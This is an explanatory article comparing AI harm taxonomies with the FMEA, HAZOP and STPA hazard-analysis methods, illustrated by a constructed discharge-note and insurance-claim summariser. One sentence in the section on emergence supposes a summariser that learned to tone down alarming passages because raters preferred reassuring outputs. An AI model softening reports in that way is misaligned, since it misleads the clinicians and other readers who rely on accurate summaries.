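# Structured hazard analysis of AI deployments: STPA, HAZOP and FMEA compared with harm taxonomies

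## Harm taxonomies, hazard analysis and the importance of the setting

Hazard analysis is the branch of safety engineering in which a team studies a particular system to find out how it could cause harm, before anyone is hurt. Three of its methods have been used in work on artificial intelligence. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team works out how each component or step can fail and what the effect would be. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the team looks for dangerous departures from what the designers intended. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the team examines how people and machines control one another and how that control can go wrong. Assessments of AI more commonly begin with a harm taxonomy, a general classification of the harms AI can cause, written without a particular deployment in mind.

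FMEA grew out of reliability work for the US military in the late 1940s, and engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed HAZOP in the 1960s. STPA is much newer. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) based it on STAMP, her model in which accidents result from inadequate control as well as from broken parts. In the *STPA Primer* (2013), she still introduced STPA as a new technique.

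An assessor's choice of approach matters more when an AI system has many uses. A firm that builds a language model may sell it to hundreds of customers, each with its own staff, procedures and clients, and a general list of harms is the same for all of them.

### One error in a hospital and at an insurer

In a constructed example, a company sells a language model that summarizes long documents. A hospital uses it to turn the record of a patient's stay into a discharge note for the family doctor. A health insurer uses the same model to summarize the medical documents that come with a claim, and a claims handler reads the summary before deciding whether to pay. Suppose doctors gave a patient a blood-thinning drug for three days and stopped it because she bled, but the summary lists the drug among her current medicines.

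In the hospital's case, the family doctor may renew the prescription, and the patient may bleed again within days, this time at home. At the insurer, the handler may take the same line as a sign of a long-standing heart condition that the claimant never declared, and refuse the claim. She then loses money and has to appeal. The insurer can still correct its decision months later, but the harm from a haemorrhage may be permanent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a similar medical risk in its profile of generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), warning that a false summary of patient information could lead doctors to a wrong diagnosis or the wrong treatment.

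Other errors rank differently in seriousness for the two readers. If the summary dates the first symptoms a month too early, the family doctor will probably treat the patient no differently, but the insurer may conclude that the illness began before the policy did. If it omits a follow-up appointment, the patient may miss a scan she needs, but the insurer loses nothing. A test that finds 98% of the model's sentences accurate cannot distinguish these cases, because the seriousness of a mistake depends on what the reader does with the summary.

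The chance of catching the mistake differs too. The ward doctor who signs the discharge note has met the patient and may remember the bleeding, whereas the claims handler has never met her. But a claimant who receives a refusal letter has good reason to dispute it, while a patient who receives a repeat prescription has little reason to suspect a mistake. These differences are part of the use context, meaning the setting of a deployment: its users, their task, the workflow around it, the safeguards in place and the people affected.

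### Losses, hazards and boundaries

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss as an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable. Injury and death are the usual examples, but the definition also covers leaked information, a failed mission or a damaged reputation, and Leveson adds legal entanglements in her introductory slides on STAMP. A wrongly refused claim therefore counts as a loss, though stakeholders may rank it below an injury.

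A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions, but not necessarily under others. A wrong discharge note, for example, does no damage if the family doctor calls the ward to check. Leveson and Thomas insist that a hazard describe the whole system and name no component, so "the model invents a medicine" would be a possible cause rather than a hazard. The hospital's hazard would be something like "a doctor treats a patient on the basis of a medication record that does not match the treatment given". A typing error or a lost page could cause the same hazard, and an analyst who started from the model's inventions would miss both. Writers on AI often use "hazard" more loosely, for any potential source of harm.

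The difference between hazards and losses depends on the system boundary, which marks what an analysis covers. Leveson and Thomas draw it around what the designers or operators have some control over. In their example of a nuclear power station, whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends partly on the wind and the location of the nearest city. Engineers control neither, so they treat the release as the hazard and the wind as part of the environment.

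For the discharge notes, the hospital controls which documents go into the model, what the doctor sees on the screen when signing, and whether to accept a new version from the vendor. It does not control how the vendor trains the model or how attentively a family doctor reads the notes. The insurer's boundary includes other things, such as how many claims a handler must close in a day and whether the handler must open the original papers before refusing a claim. An analysis of the model alone would leave out all of these factors except the training.

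Safety engineers and AI researchers use "emergent" to mean different things. In systems theory, an emergent property arises from the interaction of parts and belongs to no single part. Leveson and Thomas give the example of car ferries in Washington state. A car rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the ferries moved, the devices disabled the rental cars on board, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived, even though every device had worked as its makers intended. Something similar could happen on the ward if the model keeps to its word limit, the screen shows the summary without the full record to save space, and a tired doctor signs twenty notes at the end of a shift. Each looks defensible by itself, but together they could let a wrong prescription through.

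AI researchers usually use "emergent" differently, for a behaviour that a model acquires in training and that nobody specified. For instance, a summariser might have learned to tone down alarming passages because the people who rated its training outputs preferred reassuring ones. Such a behaviour may be surprising, but it is a property of one component. What happened on the ferries is better called an "emergent system property", and what the summariser does an "unforeseen model behaviour". A method that is good at finding one may be poor at finding the other.

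### How researchers compile harm taxonomies

Harm taxonomies come mostly out of reading. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, collected risks from research on AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics, and race and gender, as well as from civil society organisations and news reports, and then added some from their own experience at the AI company DeepMind. They arrived at 21 risks in six areas:

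- discrimination, exclusion and toxicity
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
- misinformation harms
- malicious uses
- harms from human-computer interaction
- automation, access and environmental harms

The taxonomy classified each risk as "observed" or "anticipated", depending on whether it had already occurred, and discussed where risks originate, since the origin may suggest a remedy. For example, a private address that leaks out of a model was in the training data, and developers could have removed it there. The taxonomy also listed its exclusions, including risks that depend on specific applications. That limit is sensible for a survey of a technology, but it leaves out most of what distinguishes the hospital's risks from the insurer's.

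Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) used a more formal procedure to build the taxonomy in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*. They found 85 articles through a database of computing research and 125 further sources through citations and targeted searches, then discarded 38, leaving 172. Two researchers recorded every description of harm in these sources, and the team grouped and regrouped the descriptions in three rounds. The resulting taxonomy has five types of harm, divided into twenty subtypes. Representational harms demean or erase social groups, allocative harms deprive them of resources or opportunities, and quality-of-service harms arise when a system works worse for some people than for others. Interpersonal harms include stalking and loss of privacy, and societal harms range from misinformation to environmental damage.

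NIST compiled its list through a public working group and several rounds of comment. Its profile names 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. They include "confabulation" (confident but false output), data privacy, harmful bias, information security, and "human-AI configuration", which covers people relying too much on a system or growing attached to it. NIST included only risks for which it saw empirical evidence in mid-2024 and set aside speculative risks from future systems.

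The largest collection is *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database of the risks listed in every general framework of AI risks the researchers could find. Their search returned 17,288 records. They used screening software to help narrow these to 91 documents, read those in full and kept 43. Experts later recommended another 122 documents, of which 31 qualified. The March 2026 version holds 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, up from about 770 in 43 frameworks at its launch in August 2024, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). One scheme classifies the risks by whether a human or an AI system causes them, whether they are caused on purpose, and whether they arise before or after deployment. The other sorts them by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

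Slattery and colleagues used that second scheme to measure how much of the field each framework covers. The average framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20. More than three quarters of the documents discuss failures and limitations of AI systems, while only 7% mention risks from interactions between AI agents. An assessor who starts from a single existing framework will therefore probably begin with about a third of the known subdomains.

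The figure is limited because the 24 subdomains derive from the same frameworks it measures, so a harm missing from all 74 does not lower any framework's coverage. Some frameworks also deal only with language models, so there was no reason for them to cover everything. Even a list with all 24 subdomains may not cover a particular deployment. A hospital could work from such a list and still never ask who sees the discharge note after the doctor signs it. The hospital cannot get that question from the repository, especially since Slattery and colleagues excluded taxonomies for single sectors. They advise users in a narrow field such as medical diagnostics to consult those as well.

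The table below shows where the blood-thinner error would most naturally fall in each taxonomy.

| Taxonomy | Nearest entry for the discharge note | Nearest entry for the refused claim |
|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues | Material harm from false or poor information | The same |
| Shelby and colleagues | Diminished health and well-being | Economic loss, if such errors fall on disadvantaged groups |
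| NIST | Confabulation; human-AI configuration | The same |
| Slattery and colleagues | False or misleading information; overreliance and unsafe use | The same |

Only Shelby and colleagues separate the two cases, because they sort harms by what happens to people. But they define allocative harm as withholding resources from historically marginalised groups, so a refusal that could have happened to any claimant does not quite fit.

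### From the list to an assessment

An assessor using a taxonomy goes through the list, judges which entries are relevant, scores those, and chooses mitigations for the ones that score high. Slattery and colleagues explicitly recommend the first two of these steps. They say organisations can use the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews, and can show diligence to an auditor by documenting how they dealt with each relevant one.

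The repository records neither likelihood nor severity, so the scores have to come from elsewhere. NIST defines risk as a combination of the two, and many organisations multiply one rating by the other. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which maintains the repository, now publishes a survey in which 272 experts ranked AI risks, and an assessor could use it for severity. But the experts ranked risks in general, and how much harm misinformation may do to the world is poor evidence of how much it would do in discharge notes.

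For the last step, the assessor can consult NIST's suggested actions or the MIT AI Risk Initiative's catalogue of mitigations. In a guide for AI assistants that answer questions about its resources, the Initiative instructs them to distinguish mitigations from evidence that the mitigations work. Companies have built products on the same materials. Credo AI, which sells AI governance tools, drew on the repository for a set of more than 80 risk scenarios and 100 controls, according to its head of AI in the Initiative's *About Us*.

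Suppose the hospital and the insurer each do this for the summariser. Both tick "false or misleading information", "overreliance" and "compromise of privacy", and leave weapons unticked. Both rate the likelihood of false information 3 out of 5, but the hospital rates its severity 5 and the insurer rates it 3, so their scores are 15 and 9. Both list "human review" as the mitigation. The difference in setting therefore changes only the severity rating and the resulting score. The hospital already had human review, because a doctor signs the notes. How much that review is worth would depend on whether the doctor has time to open the record and whether the screen shows it, but the list covers neither.

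The people who write taxonomies do not defend such a mechanical routine. Shelby and colleagues hold that practitioners anticipate harms best when they ground the work in a use case. They offer their taxonomy as a supplement to an organisation's existing assessment process, without guidance on how to evaluate or control the harms. NIST states that the presence of a risk varies with the use case. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023), an earlier proposal, proposes building the setting into the list itself. Each card describes a risk, who can suffer the harm, what kind of harm it is, and what has to happen for it to occur. Some text, such as a slur, does harm merely by being read, but the false medicine in the discharge note does harm only if someone prescribes or takes it. Having to write down that condition makes the assessor think about the family doctor.

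Advocates of harm taxonomies and of hazard analysis both accept that the setting matters, but their methods bring it into an assessment differently. With a taxonomy, assessors rely on their own judgement to bring in knowledge of the workflow, and a hurried or inexperienced assessor may bring in very little. FMEA, HAZOP and STPA require the team to describe the system before looking for what could go wrong.

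Harm taxonomies can help analysts notice harms that an STPA team would miss. An STPA team starts from losses that stakeholders name, and stakeholders may not think of everyone. If no one in the room has trouble making themselves understood by software, the team may never ask whether the summariser does worse on records of consultations held through an interpreter. Shelby and colleagues argue that taxonomies reduce reliance on the mental models of the people doing the analysis, but they also warn that a list can narrow its users' imagination and draw attention away from harms it does not contain. Some analysts use a taxonomy to prompt the list of losses with which STPA begins.

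Taxonomies also give people a common language. Slattery and colleagues note that "privacy" may refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. Two companies comparing their risk registers need to know which meaning each is using. A hazard analysis of one hospital's discharge notes, by contrast, is hard to compare with other analyses.

### What would make one assessment better than another

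The simplest measure is the number of relevant hazards an analysis finds. Relevance matters because any team can lengthen a list by splitting one hazard into five or by adding remote possibilities. If a team reports 40 hazards and independent experts judge 30 of them relevant to that deployment, its precision is 75%.

Missed hazards matter more for safety and are much harder to count. A team's recall is the share of real hazards it finds, which can't be calculated directly because nobody knows how many real hazards there are. Researchers can instead measure a team's findings against a list drawn up by experts, the pooled findings of several teams, or the accidents that later happened. Each of these substitutes makes some team's recall look better than it is. Pooled findings leave out hazards that every team missed. Accident records favour hazards that act quickly and visibly, so they would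 include the patient's haemorrhage but might omit a hundred quietly refused claims.

An assessment should also trace causes to someone who can act on them. Hospital managers can do little with "the model may produce false information", but the person who configures the sign-off screen can fix "the sign-off screen hides the medication record". The repository's causal scheme traces causes only in part. It attributes 42% of risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, without identifying which humans, and its compilers acknowledge that many risks come from the interaction of the two.

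A method can also be judged by whether different analysts who use it reach similar findings. If two competent teams study the same deployment and produce lists with little in common, a customer cannot know which to trust. Slattery and colleagues list as a limitation that they have not yet tested whether independent users would classify new risks in the same way. However, agreement counts in a method's favour only where the findings are specific. The hospital and the insurer agreed perfectly on "false information" and learned little from it.

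The choice of method also depends on the resources available, mainly skilled staff hours and time before a product can go into use, and for some companies on what the law requires them to document. A structured analysis takes longer than a checklist, which takes an afternoon, so an organisation with fifty AI tools may not have the staff or time to do one for each.

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with older methods such as FMEA and HAZOP, STPA found all the causal scenarios that the others found and many more, and took less time and money. Both are advocates for STPA, one of them invented it, and for evidence their handbook refers readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops. The comparisons also didn't include a harm taxonomy, so even if STPA outperformed the older methods every time, it may not give a hospital more than a good list and a thoughtful assessor would.

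The criteria can conflict, and how much each should count depends on the setting. A hospital has good reason to tolerate a long list with many false alarms if it contains the one hazard that would have killed a patient. An insurer whose mistakes are mostly reversible may prefer a short list that its staff will read, provided claimants have an effective appeal process.

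## How FMEA, HAZOP and STPA work, shown on one AI system in two settings

The summariser that the hospital and the insurer share is simple enough to analyse with all three methods. The failures, causes and scores below are invented, like the rest of the example, but the procedures are the ones engineers use.

### FMEA

A design FMEA covers the parts of a product, and a process FMEA covers the steps of a piece of work. Neither the hospital nor the insurer built the model, so a process FMEA suits them better. FMEA began as a military method. According to Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, and health care facilities and makers of medical products now use it too.

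Car makers and their suppliers have a detailed current procedure. In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a US trade body, and VDA, the German car industry association, merged their separate manuals into one handbook. Its seven steps, as VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) sets them out, would look like this at the hospital:

1. **Planning and preparation.** The team sets the boundary of the analysis and looks for an earlier FMEA to start from. The hospital chooses a ward doctor, a pharmacist, a records clerk and the technician who configures the summariser.
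2. **Structure analysis.** The team draws the process as a flow diagram. Software collects the patient's record, the model drafts the note, a doctor signs it, and software sends it to the family doctor.
3. **Function analysis.** The team writes down what each step has to achieve. For instance, the model must list every current drug with its dose.
4. **Failure analysis.** For each function, the team works out how the step could fail, why, and with what effect.
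5. **Risk analysis.** The team records the measures that already prevent or detect each failure, and scores what remains.
6. **Optimisation.** The team chooses further measures, gives each one an owner and a deadline, and checks afterwards that it worked.
7. **Documentation.** The team reports the results to management and, in the car industry, to customers.

Step 4 produces a chain of cause, failure mode and effect, and the labels depend on which step the team is studying. A missing dose is a failure mode of the drafting step, an effect of a failure in the step that collects the record, and a cause of failure at the doctor's signature.

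In step 5 the team traditionally gives each failure three scores from 1 to 10. Severity (S) measures how bad the effect is, and occurrence (O) how often the cause arises. Detection (D) runs the other way from what its name suggests, because a high score means that the failure is hard to catch. In Mississippi State University's *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria*, a 2 means that existing controls are very likely to detect the failure, and a 6 means that they are unlikely to. The same guidance tells teams to agree on each score by consensus, without averaging or voting. The risk priority number is the product of the three scores:

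RPN = S × O × D

It can range from 1 to 1,000, and the team deals with the highest numbers first. The two worksheets might include these four rows.

| Setting | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Existing detection | S × O × D = RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Note omits the dose of a heart drug | The dose appears only on a scanned chart | Family doctor prescribes a dangerous dose | Doctor reads the draft without the chart | 9 × 3 × 6 = 162 |
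| Hospital | Note lists the blood thinner as current | The order to stop it is in a nursing note that the software does not collect | Patient bleeds at home | Doctor may remember the first bleed | 9 × 4 × 5 = 180 |
| Insurer | Summary has a wrong policy number | The claim form carries two similar numbers | Payment arrives weeks late | Software compares the number with the claimant's name | 4 × 5 × 2 = 40 |
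| Insurer | Summary lists the blood thinner as current | The order to stop it is on the last page of a long file | Handler infers a heart condition and refuses the claim | Handler sees only the summary | 6 × 4 × 8 = 192 |

The claimant's right to appeal does not lower the detection score in the last row, because the team scores the chance of catching a failure before it takes effect. By the time she appeals, the insurer has already refused to pay.

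Each row of the worksheets lists a cause that somebody can remove. The technician can add nursing notes to the documents the software collects, and the insurer can redesign its form. Severity is harder to reduce, as Barsalou points out, because better prevention and detection don't make the effect of a failure any less bad. To reduce it, the hospital would have to change the system's basic design, for example by copying the drug list directly from the pharmacy's database and having the model write only the narrative.

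The occurrence scores are the weakest part of both worksheets. *FMEA Risk Priority Ranking Reference*, from the software company iGrafx, reproduces an older AIAG scale on which a score of 3 means one failure in 15,000. A factory with years of production records may know such a rate, but without such data the score is a guess. The hospital would have to check about 45,000 notes and find no missing dose to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 15,000, and it might have to start again when the vendor changed the model.

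### Why the risk priority number misleads

Multiplying the scores would be invalid even if they were accurate, because multiplication makes sense only on a scale with equal steps and a true zero. The scores are ordinal, so they rank failures without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, compares the mistake to dividing temperatures. 60 degrees Fahrenheit is not three quarters as hot as 80, because the zero on that scale is arbitrary.

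Suppose the model rarely writes a tenfold dose, and the pharmacist nearly always catches it. The team scores this 9 × 2 × 2 = 36. The model also sometimes gives an old telephone number for the ward, which the team scores 3 × 4 × 3 = 36, so this nuisance gets the same priority as a potentially fatal error.

The two products are equal only because of how the severity grades happen to be numbered. If the hospital relabelled severity grade 9 as 12, without changing its view of which failures are worse, the first product would rise to 48 and the second would stay at 36. The occurrence scores distort the comparison in the opposite direction, but there is no reason to expect the two distortions to cancel out. On the older AIAG scale, a 2 means one failure in 150,000 and a 4 means one in 2,000, so the wrong telephone number is 75 times as common as the tenfold dose, but its score is only twice as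 high.

Wheeler also found that the 1,000 possible combinations of three scores from 1 to 10 yield only 120 different products, and as many as 24 combinations share a single RPN. He proposes writing the scores side by side as a three-digit code. The four failures with RPNs of 162, 40, 36 and 36 would become 936, 452, 922 and 343, and sorting the codes would put the tenfold dose second, behind the missing dose. But this ranks failures by severity first, however much the other scores differ. As one of Wheeler's readers objected, it is hard to say whether an 811 is a higher risk than a 799, which is slightly less severe but far more frequent and almost undetectable.

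### Action priorities

The 2019 handbook replaced the product of the three scores with tables of "action priority" (AIAG, 2019). The team looks up its scores in a table and reads off High, Medium or Low. Gray (2019) reports in *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* that the tables cover all 1,000 combinations of scores and give the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another standard for vehicle makers, also introduced the method.

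For a High rating, the team must either choose further measures or document why the existing ones are adequate. For a Medium, it should do one or the other, and for a Low it may leave things as they are. Barsalou compares two failures, one with scores of 10, 6 and 2 and the other with scores of 2, 6 and 10. Under the old method, both come to 120 because the scores are multiplied, but under the new one the first is rated High and the second Low.

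Under action priority, the missing dose in the constructed worksheets is rated Medium and the wrong policy number Low. The two blood-thinner errors also swap order, with the hospital's now rated High and the insurer's Medium. RPN had put the insurer's error (192) ahead of the hospital's (180), mainly because the handler was so unlikely to notice the insurer's error. A vendor that collected worksheets from both customers would therefore have fixed the error behind the refused claim first under RPN, and the one behind the haemorrhage first under action priority.

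Action priorities don't separate the tenfold dose from the old telephone number either, because both are rated Low. The older practice was stricter about severe failures. According to a 2020 article in Quality Digest, car makers already required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. The new handbook advises management to review such failures only when their priority is High or Medium.

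The tables have oddities too. Panyukov, Kozlovskii and colleagues (2022), in *FMEA Risk Analysis on the Basis of Action Priorities*, counted 62 Lows, 16 Mediums and 22 Highs among the 100 cells. They also found that management may have to review a failure with a detection score of 1, although that score can mean the design has already ruled the failure out. They stress that the result ranks actions and does not measure risk, so a hospital should not report that its risk from the summariser is "medium".

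The change may also save work. Barsalou compared the methods on 10,000 randomly generated sets of scores. A threshold of RPN 100 required action on 5,141 of them, while only 3,199 were rated High. Acting on those rated Medium as well removed the saving. Real scores are not random, so an organisation's saving would depend on how many severe failures it has.

### HAZOP

HAZOP teams look for deviations, which can occur even when every component works. In 1963 three people at ICI spent three days a week for four months studying the design of a phenol plant. Their study led to the practice of asking systematically how each flow, pressure or temperature could deviate. The current international standard is IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016).

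The team first divides the system into nodes, sections small enough to discuss one at a time. In a chemical plant a node might be a pipe between two tanks, with flow and pressure as its parameters. The standard replaces "node" with "part" and "parameter" with "element" or "characteristic". Primatech's *Comparison of HAZOP Application Guide* (2017) attributes this change to the wish to cover industries without pipes. For the summariser, a node can be a piece of text or a decision.

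For each node, the team states the design intent and then applies a fixed list of guide words. When a guide word suggests a realistic deviation, the team records its causes, consequences and existing safeguards, and decides whether more safeguards are needed. A leader from outside the design team keeps the discussion in order, and a second person takes the minutes. The University of Auckland's *Hazard and Operability (HAZOP) Studies* describes the sessions as brainstorming, in which members must not criticise one another so much that anyone hesitates to speak.

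The hospital's team might choose the medication list as a node, with this intent: "Before the patient leaves, the note lists every drug the patient should take at home, with the right dose, and nothing else." The insurer's team might choose the medical history: "Before the handler decides, the summary gives every diagnosis relevant to the claim, with the date of the first symptoms, and nothing else." The first seven guide words in the table are standard, and teams add words such as "late" where timing matters.

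| Guide word | Hospital: medication list | Insurer: medical history |
|---|---|---|
| No | The note has no medication list | The summary has no medical history |
| More | A dose is too high | The illness appears longer than it was |
| Less | A dose is too low | The illness appears shorter than it was |
| As well as | A stopped drug appears among the current ones | A condition appears that no doctor diagnosed |
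| Part of | The drugs appear without doses | The diagnoses appear without dates |
| Reverse | "Stop" becomes "continue" | "No history of heart disease" becomes "history of heart disease" |
| Other than | The list belongs to another patient | The history belongs to another claimant |
| Late | The note arrives after the family doctor renews the old prescription | The summary arrives after the handler decides |

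Some of these overlap. The blood-thinner error could come under "as well as" or "reverse", and a team would record it once. Others could otherwise be easy to miss. "Other than" prompts the team to consider a mix-up between two people's records, which endangers the patient and breaches someone else's privacy.

The team then writes a full entry for each deviation. For "as well as" at the hospital, it finds two possible causes: the software doesn't collect the nursing note with the order to stop the drug, or the model merges the patient's admission list with her discharge list. The consequence is a second bleed. The doctor's signature is a safeguard, but the pharmacy's automatic check for dangerous drug combinations is not, because the blood thinner may be compatible with everything else she takes. The team recommends that the screen highlight any drug in the draft that is not on the latest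 medication chart.

The insurer's entry for the same guide word has a different cause. A hospital letter mentions a drug but not the reason for it, and the model supplies a diagnosis that fits. The handler then refuses the claim because the claimant did not declare the condition. The appeal process is the main safeguard, so the team makes the refusal letter a separate node, with the intent that it "gives the decision, the reason and the evidence". Applying "part of" to that intent produces a letter that gives the decision without the evidence. A claimant who receives it cannot tell that the insurer has relied on a diagnosis that was someone else's or that the model invented, and she may not know what to dispute.

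A HAZOP needs a design intent that is specific and correct. If the insurer's managers intend each handler to close 60 claims a day, a handler who does so has not deviated from the intent, even if the pace leaves no time to open the original papers. The University of Auckland's guide advises doing the study when the design is fairly firm. That may be difficult with a language model, because a vendor can replace it while the customer's screens and procedures stay the same.

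### STPA: losses, hazards and constraints

STPA starts with the losses instead. Leveson and Thomas divide the method into four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify loss scenarios. In the first step, the analysts list the losses, then list the hazards and record which losses each hazard could lead to.

| Setting | Losses | Hazards |
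|---|---|---|
| Hospital | L-1: A patient dies or suffers injury. L-2: Confidential patient information leaks. | H-1: A discharge record does not match the patient's treatment [L-1]. H-2: A discharged patient's next doctor has no current record [L-1]. H-3: A patient's record is open to people with no right to see it [L-2]. |
| Insurer | L-3: A claimant goes without money that the policy owes her. L-4: The insurer pays money that it does not owe. | H-4: A valid claim stands refused or unpaid [L-3]. H-5: An invalid claim stands approved [L-4]. |

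H-1 stops at the discharge record because the hospital's control ends there. Leveson and Thomas advise listing at most about seven to ten hazards and leaving out the word "unsafe", which adds nothing. The hospital would learn only that something is wrong from a hazard such as "The patient receives unsafe care".

The analysts then invert each hazard to get a system-level constraint. H-1 becomes "a discharge record must match the patient's treatment". A second kind of constraint covers the case where the hazard occurs anyway, such as "if a wrong record leaves the hospital, the hospital must detect and correct it before anyone prescribes from it". Neither constraint specifies a solution, so the hospital might still meet them with better software, more pharmacists or no summariser.

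### The control structure

In the second step, the analysts draw a diagram of who controls what. Authority runs from top to bottom, so arrows for control actions point down and arrows for feedback point up. The hospital's diagram has management at the top, then the ward doctor, the summariser and the patient record, which includes the discharge note.

| Controller | Controls | Control actions | Feedback |
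|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital management | Ward doctor | Sets sign-off rules and staffing | Incident reports |
| Hospital management | Summariser | Approves model versions, orders extra checks | Vendor's test results |
| Ward doctor | Summariser | Requests or rejects a draft | The draft |
| Ward doctor | Patient record | Changes prescriptions, signs the note | Medication chart, on a separate screen |
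| Summariser | Patient record | Writes the draft note | Text of the collected documents |

Analysts could disagree about whether the summariser controls anything or only informs the doctor. Leveson and Thomas think such disputes rarely matter much, because an analyst who labels a control action as feedback will find the same problem later, when examining what happens if feedback is missing or late. They also warn against assuming that instructions will be obeyed. An arrow from management to the doctor means that management can set a rule, but the doctor may not follow it.

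Drawing the diagram can reveal missing feedback before any further analysis. Leveson and Thomas derive the feedback each controller needs from its responsibilities. The ward doctor is responsible for signing only accurate notes, so she needs to know which drugs the ward has stopped. This knowledge is part of her process model, meaning what she believes about the patient's treatment. The information is on the medication chart, but the screen where she signs doesn't show the chart. Management also lacks feedback. It approves new model versions based on the vendor's tests and learns about wrong notes only if someone reports an incident.

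The insurer's structure has the same shape, with claims management, the claims handler, the summariser and the claim file. Claims management sets daily targets, and the handler pays the claim, refuses it, puts payment on hold or requests the original papers. The best feedback about wrong refusals comes from claimants who appeal, but this company sends appeals to another department, so the handler who made the mistake never hears of it.

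### Unsafe control actions

A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to provide it when it is needed; provide it when it is dangerous; provide it too early, too late or in the wrong order; or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Leveson and Thomas write that these four categories are provably complete, with subcategories for actions that are too strong, too weak or in the wrong direction. They are complete only as types of error. Analysts still have to think of the contexts in which each type would be dangerous, and two teams may think of different ones.

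A full statement of an unsafe control action (UCA) has five parts: the source, the type, the control action, the context and the link to a hazard.

| | Source | Type | Control action | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCA-1 | Ward doctor | provides | signature on the discharge note | when the note lists a drug that the ward has stopped | H-1 |
| UCA-2 | Ward doctor | does not provide | signature on the discharge note | when the patient has gone home on a new prescription | H-2 |
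| UCA-3 | Ward doctor | provides too early | signature on the discharge note | when the consultant has not yet settled the final prescription | H-1 |
| UCA-4 | Hospital management | stops too soon | pharmacists' second check of notes | when the vendor has changed the model and nobody has compared its notes with the records | H-1 |
| UCA-5 | Claims handler | provides | refusal of the claim | when the claimant never had the condition that the handler gives as the reason | H-4 |
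| UCA-6 | Claims handler | does not provide | request for the original papers | when the summary and the claim form disagree about a diagnosis | H-4, H-5 |
| UCA-7 | Claims handler | provides too late | payment | when the claimant must pay for treatment by a fixed date | H-4 |
| UCA-8 | Claims handler | continues too long | hold on payment | when the fraud team has already cleared the claim | H-4 |

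The cells of the first row form one sentence: "The ward doctor provides a signature on the discharge note when the note lists a drug that the ward has stopped [H-1]." The fourth type does not apply to a signature, which has no duration, but it does apply to a continuing check or a hold on payment.

The context has to describe the actual conditions. "The doctor signs when she wrongly believes that the list is correct" is wrong because her belief is one possible cause of the unsafe action, and the analysts have not yet looked for causes. "The doctor signs, resulting in a haemorrhage" is also wrong because it gives the result and omits the circumstances that make signing dangerous.

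STPA differs from FMEA in how it treats safeguards. In an FMEA, a good chance of detection lowers the RPN, and a team might decide not to act on the refused claim because the appeal process is effective. In STPA, UCA-5 stays on the list however good the appeal process is, because Leveson and Thomas have analysts assume the worst case, in which the safeguard does not work. They also use no probabilities at this stage, so the insurer doesn't have to invent occurrence scores, but it can't order the list by frequency. It can rank the entries by the losses they lead to, though here most would lead to the same loss.

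### Loss scenarios

The last step is to explain how each unsafe control action could happen. For UCA-1, the analysts work backwards from the signature. The doctor signs because she believes the patient still takes the blood thinner, since the draft lists it and the sign-off screen does not show the chart. The draft lists the drug because the order to stop it was in a nursing note that the software did not collect. She does not open the chart on the other screen because she has twenty notes to sign, and under the ward's procedure she has to check the diagnosis and the follow-up appointments, but the procedure does not mention drugs.

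Leveson and Thomas insist on connected accounts like this. An analyst who only listed "missing nursing note", "poor screen" and "tired doctor" could miss how the three combine, and would in effect be considering single failures, as an FMEA does.

A second type of scenario involves no unsafe control action. Suppose the doctor notices the blood thinner, deletes it and signs, but the software sends the family doctor the version it had stored before her correction. H-1 then occurs even though she did everything right. To find such cases, the analysts follow each correct action along its path and ask what could stop it from taking effect.

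For UCA-5, the handler believes the claimant had an undeclared heart condition because the summary lists a drug that people with heart conditions often take. He could discover his mistake by checking the original papers, but they are in another system and he has 60 claims to close. He has made the same mistake before and has not learned from it because the appeals department does not report its decisions back. The insurer also has a scenario of the second type, in which the handler approves the claim but no money goes out because the payment software still has an old hold on it.

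From the unsafe control actions and the scenarios, the analysts derive constraints that are more specific than those of the first step. UCA-1 becomes "the ward doctor must not sign a note that lists a drug the ward has stopped". As an instruction to a tired doctor this would achieve little, but the scenarios show what would make it possible to follow:

- The sign-off screen must show the medication chart beside the draft and mark every difference.
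- The software must send the version that the doctor signed.
- The pharmacists' second check must continue until someone has compared the new model's notes with the records.

At the insurer, UCA-5 becomes "the handler must not refuse a claim because of a condition that the claimant never had". The handler must therefore open the original page for any diagnosis that would justify a refusal. The appeals department must report its decisions to the handler concerned, and claims management must set a daily target that leaves handlers time to read the original pages.

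STPA can also miss hazards. Baumgart, of Volvo Autonomous Solutions, and Punnekkat, of Mälardalen University, applied it to driverless vehicles that carry stone around a quarry. In a simplified case where an operator takes remote control of a vehicle, they identified 15 unsafe control actions in their first brainstorming session. But they argue in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* that STPA analysts examine one control action at a time, and so cannot find hazards that arise from a combination of actions or from two machines having different information about the situation. They propose adding a formal model of the states each machine can be in.

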